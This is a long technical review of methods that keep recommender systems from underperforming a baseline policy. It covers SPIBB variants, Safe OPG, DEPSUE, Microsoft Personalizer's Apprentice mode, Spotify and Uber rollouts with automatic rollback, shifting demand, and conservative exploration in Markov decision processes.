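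In a simulation of customers using a website, the state included the stage of the visit and the customer's satisfaction, but the baseline policy ignored satisfaction. With little data, the approximation clearly outperformed the other methods over 40 runs. A policy that treated the estimated model as accurate could perform much worse than the baseline.

#### Copying the baseline where data are thin

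Laroche and colleagues propose a simpler method called SPIBB (Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping). It counts how often each choice occurs in each state. Where the count is below a minimum *N*, the new policy must make that choice exactly as often as the baseline does.

Suppose the old page shows one type of visitor shoes 60% of the time, coats 30% and hats 10%, and the log has too few displays of hats. The new policy must also show hats 10% of the time. It gives the remaining 90% to shoes or coats, whichever looks better in the data.

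SPIBB has to know the baseline's probabilities, which a service can obtain if the old system is still running. With probability 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by at most

4*V*/(1 − γ) × √((2/*N*) ln(2*SA* × 2^*S*/δ)),

minus the improvement that the model predicts. *S* is the number of states, *A* is the number of choices, and *V* is the largest possible total reward. The discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future.

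In practice, this guarantee is too loose to be much use. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states, four choices, a γ of 0.95 and total rewards between 0 and 1. With an *N* of 20 and a δ of 5%, the formula allows a shortfall of about 128, although no policy can fall more than 1 below the baseline. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 33 million observations of each choice in each state.

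The useful evidence comes from simulations in which Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets and averaged the worst 1% of results. A method that trusted its data sometimes learned disastrous policies, even from large logs, because the baseline had made some choices so rarely that one or two lucky outcomes made them look excellent. SPIBB with an *N* of 20 was safe and came close to the best possible policy on large datasets. A variant that can make a poorly known choice less often than the baseline, but not more often, did better still in most tests, although it has no proof of safety.

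#### A safety proof that failed

*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces SPIBB's fixed minimum with a gradual rule. The new policy may change any of the baseline's probabilities, but changes to uncertain choices use up more of a fixed allowance, ε. The paper claims to prove that the method is safe, and two later papers repeat the claim.

Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) show in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that the proof depends on a false assumption. The assumption is that the average uncertainty about the next choice is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the present one, or about 1.05 times when γ is 0.95. If a home page leads to four product pages equally often, each product page has about a quarter of the home page's data. Uncertainty is proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations,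 so it is about twice as high on the product pages. For any γ above about 0.71, even two equally likely next pages violate the assumption.

Scholl and colleagues checked the assumption on randomly generated problems like those in the 2019 paper's tests. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and data for which the assumption held throughout.

Their repaired algorithm, Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, also requires that in every state the new policy's choices look at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the rewards that followed each choice in the log. If those observations are independent, the shortfall is at most ε*G*/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, where *G* is the largest possible total reward. The researchers still regard the original SPIBB, with its fixed minimum, as provably safe.

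The repaired guarantee is also hard to use. With a γ of 0.95, the permitted shortfall is 20 times ε*G*, so ε must be well below 0.05 for the limit to be informative. In their performance tests, Scholl and colleagues set ε to 1 or 2 and δ to 1, values at which the theorem guarantees nothing. They found that the provably safe algorithms need huge amounts of data before their bounds become useful. The best performer in the SPIBB family was another new variant, which has no guarantee.

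#### Leaving uncertain cases to the baseline

SPIBB relies on counting, which works poorly when almost every visitor's context is unique. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) identify uncertain cases by finding where good policies disagree. Their method handles choices between two options, such as whether to send a customer a discount.

The algorithm first finds the policy with the highest estimated value and all others that are nearly as good on the available data. It turns each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the top policy. It then uses fresh data to pick the best abstaining policy, giving a small bonus for each abstention. The baseline decides the cases where this policy abstains.

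The combined policy must still pass a test on separate data. The algorithm calculates a lower bound on how much the policy's value exceeds the baseline's, and accepts the policy only if that bound is above zero. A larger bonus leaves more cases to the baseline, so the algorithm tries several bonuses and returns the first policy that passes.

In simulations with a δ of 5%, the algorithm returned a policy worse than the baseline in at most 5% of runs. With 500 observations or fewer, it performed worse than simply testing the policy with the highest estimate. With 1,000 or more, it found improvements more often than the other methods did, and the improvements were larger. All the data were synthetic, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a real service's logs.

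### New items without data

When a streaming service adds films that its baseline policy has never shown, their propensity is zero and the logs contain no rewards for them. Importance weighting in effect treats their reward as zero, so it underestimates any policy that shows them. If a new policy gives 10% of visits to new films and otherwise copies the baseline, its estimate will be about 10% below the baseline's, however good those films are.

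*Safely Exploring Novel Actions* proposes two methods for this problem. Safe OPG (Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient) applies a test like that of Thomas and colleagues during training, with the threshold at 95% of the average logged reward. It splits the log in half. On the first half, it adjusts the policy to increase the reward that a model predicts, while a second term pulls the policy towards logged choices that earned a reward. After each adjustment, it uses the other half to calculate the lower bound. The algorithm then strengthens the pull if the bound is below the threshold and weakens it if the bound is above.

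The researchers built a simulator from the MovieLens film ratings and drew 1,000 films at random. The logging policy could show 800 of them and never showed the other 200. They tried seven logging policies, whose values ranged from 65% to 94% of the best possible, and ran each method 30 times on 500,000 logged recommendations from each policy.

Ordinary off-policy learning, which relies on the reward model, broke the 95% limit in all 60 runs with the two best logging policies. With the best one, it earned an average of 81% of the logging policy's reward. The model rated new films about as highly as those in the log, which was too high because a good logging policy had already been choosing films that users liked. A version that deliberately gave low estimates to films with uncertain rewards overrated the familiar films instead, and it broke the limit in 42 of 90 runs with three of the weaker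 logging policies.

Safe OPG stayed within the limit in all 210 runs but rarely recommended new films. New films made up at least 10% of recommendations in only 30 runs, and 28 of those used the same logging policy.

#### Several deployments instead of one

The second method, DEPSUE (Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning for Safe User Exploration), deploys *K* policies one after another, each trained on the previous one's log. Any surplus over the threshold gives later policies room to explore, like an exploration budget in online learning, but the policy changes only a few times. For example, if the threshold is 4.75% and the first policy earned 5.5%, the second policy's lower bound only has to exceed 4.0%.

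In the MovieLens test, new films reached a 10% share in 103 runs with five deployments, up from 30. With the weakest logging policy, the average reward rose from 1.04 to 1.25 times the logging policy's. The researchers write in the main text that DEPSUE always met the limit, but their appendix lists five violations, all with five deployments. These occurred with the three best logging policies, in 1, 3 and 1 of the 30 runs. Even the worst violation was narrow, with a reward 93.6% of the logging policy's.

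A second experiment used Wiki10-31K, a collection of about 20,000 documents with topic labels. Each policy picked a label for a document. A suitable label earned a reward 80% of the time and an unsuitable one 20%. The logging policy covered 8,000 labels, and another 2,000 were new. The researchers also tested a version of Zhu and Kveton's 95% rule that picks new labels at random the other 5% of the time. Each cell below gives the results for a poor, a medium and a near-optimal logging policy, in that order.

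| Method | Runs out of 30 that broke the limit | Reward relative to the logging policy | Share of new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-policy learning | 30, 30, 30 | 0.84, 0.67, 0.56 | 17%, 12%, 13% |
| The same with low estimates for uncertain labels | 30, 30, 30 | 0.84, 0.69, 0.59 | 28%, 25%, 30% |
| 95% logging policy, 5% random new labels | 0, 0, 0 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 5%, 5%, 5% |
| Safe OPG (one deployment) | 0, 0, 0 | 1.09, 1.10, 1.04 | 9%, 3%, 1% |
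| DEPSUE, two deployments | 0, 0, 0 | 1.06, 1.09, 1.03 | 10%, 4%, 1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 0, 0, 2 | 1.03, 1.01, 0.97 | 11%, 7%, 2% |

The ordinary methods broke the limit in every run. DEPSUE broke it in 2 of 30 runs with five deployments and a near-optimal logging policy, although the researchers write that it satisfied the limit "perfectly". Two failures in 30 may be within the accepted failure probability, δ, but the paper does not give its value. Thirty runs are also too few to establish a low failure rate. A method that fails 9% of the time would still complete 30 runs without a failure about one time in 17.

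A company's tuned system probably most resembles the near-optimal logging policy. With that policy, the simple 95% rule did better than DEPSUE with five deployments on all three measures. It never broke the limit, earned slightly more and showed twice as many new labels. Safe OPG earned more than either but showed hardly any new labels. DEPSUE's advantage is clearer when the logging policy is poor, which leaves more room to build up a margin.

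#### Checking the policies afterwards

The researchers tested whether it would have been enough to train a policy by an ordinary method and then check it on fresh logs. They did this for the 210 policies that each of the two ordinary methods had learned in the MovieLens test. They accepted a policy if its estimated value was higher than the logging policy's, with no safety margin required.

A reward model accepted every policy that was worse than the baseline. Importance weighting accepted 10% of the worse policies from one method and rejected 78% of the better ones. For the other method, it accepted 32% of the worse policies and rejected 42% of the better ones. A combination of the two techniques accepted 72% of the worse policies from the first method and 47% from the second. A confidence bound would have rejected some of these worse policies, but it would also have rejected more good ones.

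### When the logs cannot support the test

If a system always shows the same item in a given context, its logs contain no data on any alternative in that context, just as they contain none on a new film. Its propensities are 1 for the item it shows and 0 for everything else, so importance weighting can't evaluate a policy that chooses differently. SPIBB would have too few observations of any alternative and would copy the baseline. SEA requires a baseline that makes some of its choices at random.

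A service can add randomness to its old system, but a small amount provides little information about each item. If the service picks at random from 100 items on 5% of visits, an item that the system would not otherwise show has a 0.05% chance of being shown. To evaluate a new policy that always shows that item in the same context, the service would weight each logged reward for the item by 2,000.

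The service must also record the propensities correctly. Suppose the old system showed item B on 10% of visits, as in the first example, but the log gives its propensity as 5%. Each click on B then counts as 18 clicks instead of 9, and the estimate for the new policy rises from 7.7% to 14.9%. If the log gives 20%, the estimate falls to 4.2%. The confidence bound does not account for such errors. In their ranking tests, Jagerman and colleagues calculated propensities from the same formula they used to simulate users' attention. A real service would have to estimate how likely people are to look at each position.

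Sawarni and colleagues address unknown propensities with a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts from a model's prediction of the reward and uses estimated propensities to correct that prediction with the logged results. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the two models, so it is small if both are fairly accurate. The log must still include everything that influenced both the old system's choices and the rewards, and both options must have had some minimum chance of appearing. If the old system offered discounts mainly to customers whom staff had marked as loyal, and the log omits that mark, the estimate will count sales that came from loyalty as an effect of the discount.

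Even with perfect logs, a service that tests many policies is more likely to accept a bad one. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing two policies on the same data can double this risk. If a team tests 20 unrelated candidates that are all slightly too weak, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass about 64% of the time.

One remedy is to choose a single candidate on separate data, as Thomas and colleagues do. Another is to divide δ by the number of candidates, as Sawarni and colleagues do to allow for their different bonuses. Dividing δ moderately increases the data needed. With the formula of Thomas and colleagues, testing 20 candidates at an overall δ of 5% takes about 1.8 times as much data as testing one.

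Safe OPG is open to the same criticism, because it tests the policy on the test half of the log after each of 10,000 training steps and adjusts the policy based on the result. Each test reveals only one number, so the effect may be small, but the final policy is no longer independent of the data used to approve it. A service could restore that independence by splitting the log into three parts and using the third only once, just before deployment.

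## How commercial services use a baseline in production

Microsoft's Personalizer service first trained its model to imitate the customer's existing system, which served as the baseline. During this stage, called Apprentice mode, visitors saw only the baseline's choices. The customer then switched the service by hand to Online mode, in which the model decided what visitors saw.

### How Apprentice mode worked

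Each visit in Apprentice mode went through five steps:

1. The application's existing logic picked an item, as it had always done.
2. The application sent Personalizer a list of possible items with that pick in first place, together with features describing the items and the context.
3. Personalizer returned the first item, whatever its model would have preferred, and the application showed it.
4. The application calculated the reward and sent it to Personalizer, which logged it.
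5. Personalizer trained the model to pick the first item in similar contexts.

Rewards apparently played no part in this training. Microsoft told developers that reporting rewards did not affect the training and mainly prepared the application for Online mode. However, Microsoft's comparison of the two modes describes the model as learning from the default item's rewards.

Personalizer's Apprentice mode was meant to avoid poor early choices. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions*, the service needed a few thousand reward reports before it ranked items effectively. In Apprentice mode, a new model could improve without any visitor seeing its mistakes, and developers could check that their application was sending useful features.

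A customer with old logs could replay them through Apprentice mode instead of waiting for live traffic. Microsoft estimated that the model might need about 50,000 past events to match the existing logic 60–80% of the time, though some customers would need more or fewer. It also warned that old data are often incomplete, so good results on them might not predict performance in Online mode.

Microsoft advised customers to switch to Online mode once the match reached 60–80%, because a perfect match was unlikely. Its configuration guide instead recommended a rolling average of 75–85%. If the match was still too low after two weeks, customers could add features that distinguished the items better or temporarily cut the list to fewer than ten items.

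### Matching the baseline is not beating it

Personalizer reported how closely its model matched the baseline as the ratio of the reward the model would have earned to the baseline's reward over the latest 1,000 events. Visitors never saw the model's picks when they differed from the baseline's, so the model could presumably earn a reward only when the two agreed. That would explain why Microsoft told customers that the model could never outperform the baseline in this mode.

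The ratio was also imprecise when rewards were rare. With a click rate of 5%, 1,000 visits produce about 50 clicks. If a model agrees with the baseline on 70% of visits, the measured ratio will fall between roughly 57% and 83% in 95% of cases, a wider range than the one Microsoft recommended for switching.

Even an exact match rate would not show whether the model was better than the old system. Suppose the old page shows the same best-seller to 70% of visitors. A model that always picks the best-seller would match it 70% of the time without learning anything about individual visitors. Another model may match only 50% of the time because it has found better items for the other half, yet Apprentice mode would rate it lower. Microsoft told customers not to use the mode to measure improvement. An A/B test would not help at this stage, because both groups would see the baseline's choices.

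Apprentice mode worked less well where editors picked the items by hand. An editor may promote a story because a celebrity is in the news, and the model can't imitate that decision if none of its features capture that reason. Microsoft suggested asking editors what influenced them and adding those factors as features. Alternatively, the customer could try Online mode, either for a while or in an A/B test, and compare its results with the baseline's.

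A learning system may easily outperform a baseline that is hard to imitate. Microsoft Research's *Real World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes projects that used the research platform behind Personalizer. At Complex.com, the platform ran for more than two years and raised the click rate by an average of 30% over the editors' suggested ranking. On three pages of Microsoft's Surface website in Japan, it drew 80% more clicks than the designers' original layout in an A/B test.

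The summary of these projects doesn't give confidence intervals, and not every baseline was hard to beat. The 60% gain reported for the Xbox home screen was over a policy that chose at random. The Xbox team did follow the order recommended for offline learning, first estimating the effect from two weeks of logged data and running the system live five months later.

### The switch had no limit on losses

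In Online mode, Personalizer usually showed the item its model rated highest. It explored by showing a different item on a percentage of visits set by the customer, according to Microsoft's *How Personalizer works*. An example configuration from Microsoft sets this percentage at 20%. Personalizer then matched each reward to the choice that produced it and retrained the model at regular intervals.

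This procedure did not compare the total reward with a minimum before making the next choice. Suppose the model agrees with the old page on 70% of visits, each list has ten items, and the exploration rate is 20%. After the switch, visitors see the old page's choice about 57% of the time. If every other item earned nothing, the service would lose about 43% of its reward. Conservative UCB with a 10% tolerance and no initial data would show the baseline on at least 90% of visits.

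The other items would normally earn something, but to stay within Zonlex's 10% limit, they would need to earn an average of about 77% of what the old choices earn. That is plausible for some shops but not guaranteed. Zonlex could also give Personalizer only 23% of visits, which would limit the loss to 10% of total revenue even in the worst case.

A manager who saw the reward fall could use Microsoft's control panel to return Personalizer to Apprentice mode. The switch required no change to the application's calls to Personalizer, but a person had to notice the problem and decide to act.

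Microsoft stopped customers from creating new Personalizer resources on 20 September 2023, and its *Ending Support in 2026* confirms the retirement date of 1 October 2026. The company recommended moving to learning-loop, an open-source project, but the retirement notice doesn't specify whether learning-loop keeps Apprentice mode. Personalizer's models ran on Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning library that works without Microsoft's cloud.

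### Spotify's test before release

Spotify tests its recommendation systems against a control group that keeps an existing version. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule the company uses to recommend whether to release a change. The change must meet all four conditions:

- At least one *success metric*, such as minutes of music played, is significantly better than in the control group.
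- Every *guardrail metric* shows significant evidence that any loss is smaller than a set margin. Podcast minutes could be a guardrail, in case people play more music only by listening to fewer podcasts.
- No metric is significantly worse. This includes the success and guardrail metrics as well as others, such as the share of users whose app crashes.
- No check finds a fault in the experiment itself, such as groups of the wrong size.

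The guardrail margin resembles the tolerance in a conservative bandit, but the rule as a whole is stricter. Suppose the margin for podcast minutes is 1%. If the estimated range for the change is −0.5% to +0.3%, the guardrail passes. If the range is −1.6% to +0.8%, the guardrail fails, because the data can't rule out a loss of more than 1%. If the range is −0.6% to −0.2%, the loss is within the margin, but Spotify would still advise against release because podcast minutes have clearly fallen.

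Adding guardrails makes it harder for a good change to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore give each test more data. By their basic formula, ten guardrails and one success metric would each need about a 98% chance of passing to keep the overall chance at 80%. Raising a guardrail's chance from 80% to 98% takes roughly 2.3 times as many users.

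The significance level for guardrails doesn't need this correction. Adding a guardrail can only block a release, so unlike adding a candidate policy, it doesn't raise the risk of approving a bad one.

Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, explains that every experiment must include company-wide guardrail metrics, such as app stability and core engagement, and others specific to the feature. It is unclear how many of the 42% made anything worse, because Rydberg first describes them as experiments in which guardrails detected a regression, then includes changes that merely failed to improve their target. People make the final decision, which Rydberg describes as "a judgment call" when an experiment does well on its main metric but badly on a guardrail.

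According to Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, the company uses contextual bandits to personalise content and tests each one as a new version against an older system or a fixed design. It does not use ordinary multi-armed bandits to run experiments because they usually optimise a single metric, while Spotify wants to track several, and because some results, such as whether users stay, take weeks to arrive.

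### Staged rollouts and automatic rollback

A successful A/B test doesn't rule out problems at full scale, such as servers that can't handle the extra load. Spotify therefore releases many changes through a *rollout*, which gives the new version to a growing share of users. Ankargren explains in *Experiment like Spotify* that the remaining users keep the default experience as a control group. A rollout tracks only guardrail metrics because its purpose is to catch harm. It uses sequential tests, which let the company check results repeatedly without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm.

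Spotify's *What is a Progressive Rollout?* recommends limiting a new release to a low percentage of users for a day or two, since crashes and broken features usually show up within hours. Exposing few users limits the loss even before any test detects a problem.

Spotify's *What is an Auto-Rollback?* explains how the company's experimentation product can end a rollout automatically. The platform continuously compares users who have the new version with those who don't. If a chosen guardrail crosses its threshold, the platform sets the new version's share to 0%, and users get the old version on their next request. This takes seconds and, as Spotify notes elsewhere, requires no new software deployment.

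Spotify recommends automatic rollback when crashes, errors or severe delays increase, because these clearly make the product worse. It advises leaving decisions based on engagement and revenue to human judgment. Fewer clicks may mean that people find what they want sooner, and revenue figures are noisy when few users have the new version. Research on conservative bandits usually uses clicks and revenue as rewards, so those algorithms automate decisions that Spotify advises leaving to people.

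False alarms are another reason for caution. With ten independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 40% of harmless rollouts would trigger at least one alarm. At a 1% rate, the stricter level Spotify suggests for automatic rollback, about 10% would. A false alarm takes up the team's time, but users just go back to the old version.

Uber built a similar system for its apps. It monitors crashes, frozen screens and changes in how often users reach steps such as signing in or requesting a trip. If it detects a regression, it reverses the release. Otherwise, the release continues on the schedule the engineers set. Uber reports thousands of automatic rollouts and says the system doubled the speed of releases.

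A service can return to the old version much faster than it can discover that the new one is worse. For a metric with an average of about 0.8, Uber needs at least 18,000 users across both groups to be 90% confident of no regression larger than 3%. If that metric is the share of users who complete a step, Zonlex, with a 5% click rate, would need about 76 times as many users, or 1.4 million, for the same relative precision. During a rollout, a service can therefore stop a serious fault within hours but miss a small loss of clicks.

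*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix first gives new software to a small group, called a canary test, and monitors the results continuously so that it can stop a faulty release early.

### When the software fails

A service also needs something to show when its recommender fails to return a recommendation. Personalizer, for example, returned an error when a customer on the free tier exceeded the request limit, and it sometimes had temporary faults. Such errors don't indicate whether the model's recommendations are good, and the application has to show something else on the same visit, without waiting for a statistical test.

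An application that followed Microsoft's instructions put its old system's choice first in every list it sent, so it could show that choice if no answer came back. Other services may have only a simple default, such as a list of best-sellers. Spotify (2020) describes a system in which every adjustable property of its app, such as the number of shelves on the home page, has a default value. These defaults keep the app usable but may earn less than the old policy.

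A fallback for server faults may not work as a fallback for poor recommendations, and vice versa. A best-seller list stored on the visitor's phone works during a server fault, but it may be a poor replacement for a recommender whose rewards have fallen. The old recommender may be the right replacement in that case, but it may be unavailable during a server fault because it runs on the same machines as the new one.

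The log should record which visits used an emergency list. Suppose the learner's click rate is 5%, the emergency list's is 2%, and the list appears on 10% of visits. If the service attributes all visits to the learner, the learner's click rate appears to be 4.7%. A manager might then replace a good policy because of a drop caused by servers that need repair.

### How practice differs from the algorithms

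| System | What triggers a return to the old choice | Who or what decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | The lowest plausible exploration budget would fall below zero | The algorithm | On the same visit |
| Personalizer in Online mode | No automatic trigger | The customer | After someone changes the setting |
| Spotify, reliability metrics | A significant rise in crashes, errors or delays | The platform | Seconds after detection |
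| Spotify, engagement and revenue | Evidence of a loss | The team | After human review, then seconds |
| Uber | A regression in crashes, freezes or app use | The platform | Once enough users have seen the change |
| Emergency default | An error or no answer | The application | On the same visit |

There is no known published account of a company running a conservative bandit on live traffic. Some companies may use one, since they keep many details of their systems private. Research papers use examples such as the fictional Zonlex to explain why a company might want such an algorithm, but these examples are not evidence that any company uses one. The conservative-bandit papers discussed earlier tested their methods on simulations or public datasets, as Lin and Moothedath still did in 2026.

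Companies run bandits, and some of their safeguards have aims similar to those of a baseline policy. Avito's design uses an existing model to restrict exploration, and Zhu and Kveton describe an industry practice of reserving 95% of traffic for the current system. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (2023) compares a UCB learner with a control group of equal size, but the control group can also benefit from what the learner discovers.

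Companies probably like rollouts because one procedure works for any change, whether a new learning algorithm or a new button. A company doesn't need a correct reward model or a known baseline value, and it can watch several metrics at once. However, rollouts don't guarantee that the learner's total loss stays within a limit at every moment.

A series of rollouts can also lose more than any single rollout is allowed to. Each rollout compares the new version with the current one, which may be slightly worse than its predecessor. Rydberg warns that a 0.2% loss in a metric nobody watches is easy to miss and that such losses add up. Ten of them would leave the metric about 2% lower. A conservative bandit with a fixed baseline would count the whole loss against its limit.

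Users in a *holdback group* keep the old version through several releases, so the service can compare them with other users to measure the combined effect of those releases. Spotify's *Coming Soon* lists managing these groups as one function of the company's experimentation platform. The group has to be large enough for the service to detect a 2% loss, and its members miss any real improvements for as long as the comparison lasts.

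## When past rewards no longer describe the present

Zonlex's threshold of 4.75% allows a new page to get up to 5% fewer clicks than the old one, but only while the old page's click rate stays at the 5% recorded in the logs. If demand falls and the old page's click rate drops to 4.5%, the old page itself falls below the threshold, and the service has no acceptable page to fall back on. If demand rises and the old page would get 5.5%, a new page with a click rate of 4.8% still passes, even though it gets about 13% fewer clicks than the old page would.

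A larger log reduces the sampling error but still reflects the old demand. In an online algorithm, the mistake also builds up. After a million visits at the higher demand, the learner appears to be 500 clicks above its minimum but is actually 4,250 below the correct minimum.

### How quickly rewards can change

In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) used importance weighting to estimate a new policy's click rate over about 300,000 visits to the website of a large hotel and entertainment company. Within several days, the estimate fell from 10% to almost zero, then mostly recovered. The difference between the first 100,000 visits and the next 60,000 was far too large to be due to chance. On a bank's website, the same test found no difference between early and late visits.

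A service can set its standard from recent visits alone, but with 10,000 visits it could estimate Zonlex's click rate only to within about 8.5%. Theocharous and colleagues tried forecasting the next value from the trend instead of averaging the whole history. On the hotel data, this reduced the typical error from 3.6 percentage points to 2.5. On the bank data, forecasting and averaging did equally well.

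In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak, Jordan and colleagues use such forecasts to test whether a candidate policy should replace the baseline. Their method, SPIN, estimates from the logs how each policy would have performed in past periods, fits a curve to each set of estimates and extends both curves into the future. It then compares the bounds on the two forecasts in the same way as SEA.

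SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender in which users' interests changed with the seasons, with the accepted chance of deploying a worse policy set at 5%. Its failure rate was 4.7% when interests changed slowly and 6.6% when they changed fastest. A similar test that assumed constant rewards failed 19.8% of the time under slow change and 11.9% under the fastest. It failed less often under fast change because its estimates varied so much that it rarely approved a new policy. Under slow change, its estimates varied less but were still wrong, so it approved worse policies more often.

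SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the service's own choices don't cause the change. The first assumption fails when a news story suddenly makes a product popular, and the second fails when users tire of items because the service keeps recommending them.

### Running the baseline alongside the learner

A control group makes a forecast unnecessary. If Zonlex keeps the old page on a random 10% of visits, the minimum for the other 90% changes with demand. It falls to 4.28% when the old page earns 4.5% and rises to 5.23% when the old page earns 5.5%. In the second case, the learner now fails to meet the minimum because it earns 4.8%.

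The control group has to remain even after the learner has proved better. If the learner gets clicks on 5.5% of visits and the old page on 5%, keeping 10% of visits on the old page loses 500 clicks per million visits. Conservative algorithms don't reserve this traffic. CLUCB, for example, eventually stops returning to the baseline, and from then on it collects no new data on the baseline's performance.

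Changes also take longer to detect with a small control group. Zonlex needs about 29,000 visits to the old page to measure a 5% click rate to within 5% of its value. If the old page gets a tenth of the traffic, that requires about 290,000 visits in total, nearly as many as in the whole hotel dataset, where the rate collapsed and recovered.

### When the learner changes the control group

The control group shows what the old system would earn on its own only if the learner doesn't affect that group's results. On most platforms, the control group and the learner's group share stock, creators and often training data.

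Suppose the learner promotes a shop's most popular shoes until they sell out. The old page, which serves as the baseline, relied on those shoes for clicks, so its click rate drops from 5% to 4.5%. If the learner's click rate is 4.4%, it looks only 2% worse than the baseline, although it is 12% below the rate the old page would have had if the learner had never run.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, describe a field experiment on a large recommendation platform where the groups affected each other through training data. The new algorithm recommended more recently published content, and its users consumed more of it. Users in the control group also began to consume more recent content, although their algorithm had not changed, because it was learning from the behaviour of both groups. This kind of error is called "symbiosis bias". The experimenters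 had assigned whole countries to one group or the other to limit the chance that users were influencing their friends. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) is the original source for the experiment.

Sharing data can even make the worse of two algorithms look better. Li, Wang and Wang analyse a greedy algorithm, which always shows the option with the best average so far. On its own, it may settle permanently on the wrong option, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of visits. When it shares data with a UCB learner, its regret stays below a constant, because the UCB learner does the exploring and incurs the regret that comes with it.

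For example, suppose option A has a click rate of 5% and option B 6%, but a greedy baseline got unusually few clicks when it tried B and now always shows A. The learner picks at random on 10% of visits and otherwise shows B, so its click rate is 5.95%. Once the baseline trains on the learner's data, it switches to B and reaches 6%. The learner then scores 0.8% worse than the baseline in the test, although it does 19% better than the baseline would without that data.

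A fixed page layout can't gain in this way, because it doesn't learn. According to Li, Wang and Wang, the comparison also still identifies the better algorithm when the worse one's fault is exploring too much. They suggest watching overall performance as the company gives more traffic to the apparent winner. If it falls, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. Seasonal demand could cause the same fall, so the check works best over short periods.

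#### Keeping the groups apart

The company can train each algorithm only on its own group's data. This removes the bias, but if the control group gets 10% of the traffic, its algorithm learns from a tenth of the data and may perform worse than the old system did at full scale. The company also has to train and store two sets of models. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes keeping the pooled data but weighting each record by the estimated probability that it came from the group whose model is being trained.

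Alternating the two systems over time gives each one all the traffic for a while, but their effects overlap. A customer may see a sofa under one system and buy it under the other.

Separate training data don't help if the learner changes the content itself. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) examines this problem on a short-video platform with billions of users. Showing new and little-known videos helps the platform discover good ones, which can then reach everybody, including the control group. The researchers divided the videos as well as the users, so that each group could benefit only from discoveries in its own share of the videos.

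*PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that Pinterest, the image-sharing service, evaluated this design and found significant drawbacks. An experiment on a small percentage of users can show them only the same small percentage of the content. This makes the service worse for them, distorts measurements of their behaviour and limits how many experiments can run at once. Pinterest instead measures the cumulative value of exploration with a long-term holdout for fresh content, and found that better retention outweighed the short-term losses.

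### When going back doesn't undo the damage

In an ordinary conservative bandit, each visit handled by the baseline adds a fixed share of its reward to the exploration budget. This accounting fails if the learner's choices have changed the customers or the stock, because the baseline then starts from a worse position than if it had run all along.

Suppose the old page earns 100 a day from satisfied customers and 80 from annoyed ones, and the tolerance is 10%. The minimum is 90 a day, since the customers would have stayed satisfied under the old page. If an experiment annoys them and they take 20 days to recover, the service earns only 80 a day during that time, and the budget shrinks by 10 a day even though the old page is back. The learner needs a reserve of 200 to cover the recovery, on top of whatever the experiment lost.

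*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, by the four researchers who improved CUCB and CLUCB, deals with this case by modelling how each choice changes the system's state.

The researchers compare the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the learner actually chose with what the baseline would have earned from the same starting state. They don't use long-run averages, because these leave out the losses while the system moves from one state to another. The rewards received are also unsuitable because they depend on luck, as they do in the bandit case. An average over everything the algorithm might have done would include runs that never happen, since the service goes through only one.

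#### How the algorithm checks a policy

The algorithm, CUCRL2, runs each policy for a stretch of time before choosing again:

1. It uses all its data, including data from the baseline, to set limits on the reward of each choice in each state and on the probabilities of the states that follow.
2. It finds the policy with the highest long-run average reward under any model within those limits.
3. It calculates the lowest plausible total for every stretch so far and for the proposed one.
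4. It runs the new policy if the combined total meets the minimum, and otherwise runs the baseline.

The check in the last step amounts to

sum over all stretches of (*T*ⱼ*g*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ) ≥ (1 − α) × (*tg*₀ + *h*₀).

*T*ⱼ is the length of a stretch, *g*ⱼ is the lowest plausible long-run average reward of the policy in use, and *h*ⱼ is the most reward that policy could lose by starting in a bad state. The baseline's values, *g*₀ and *h*₀, are known, and *t* is the total time. The algorithm subtracts *h*ⱼ for every stretch because the previous policy may have left the system in a bad state.

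The researchers tested CUCRL2 on a simulated shop that can hold six items and orders stock each month. The baseline earns an average of 0.565 a month, and its best and worst starting states differ by 0.651 in total reward. With a tolerance of 10%, each month on the baseline adds 0.0565 to the budget, but the check first subtracts the 0.651 difference. A stretch on the baseline must therefore last 12 months before it adds anything overall.

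#### What the proof and the simulation show

CUCRL2 stays within the limit at every step with probability at least 1 − 2δ/5. It builds on UCRL2, which has no safeguard, and the regret of both grows roughly as the square root of time. The proven upper bound on the time CUCRL2 spends on the baseline also grows as the square root of time, whereas CLUCB's is constant. For the shop, with seven stock levels, seven possible orders, a tolerance of 10% and a δ of 5%, CUCRL2's bound is more than 30 million months.

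The proof also requires that every state be reachable from every other under any policy. For example, an annoyed customer must be able to become satisfied again. A customer who permanently closes an account breaks this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover losses that returning to the baseline cannot repair.

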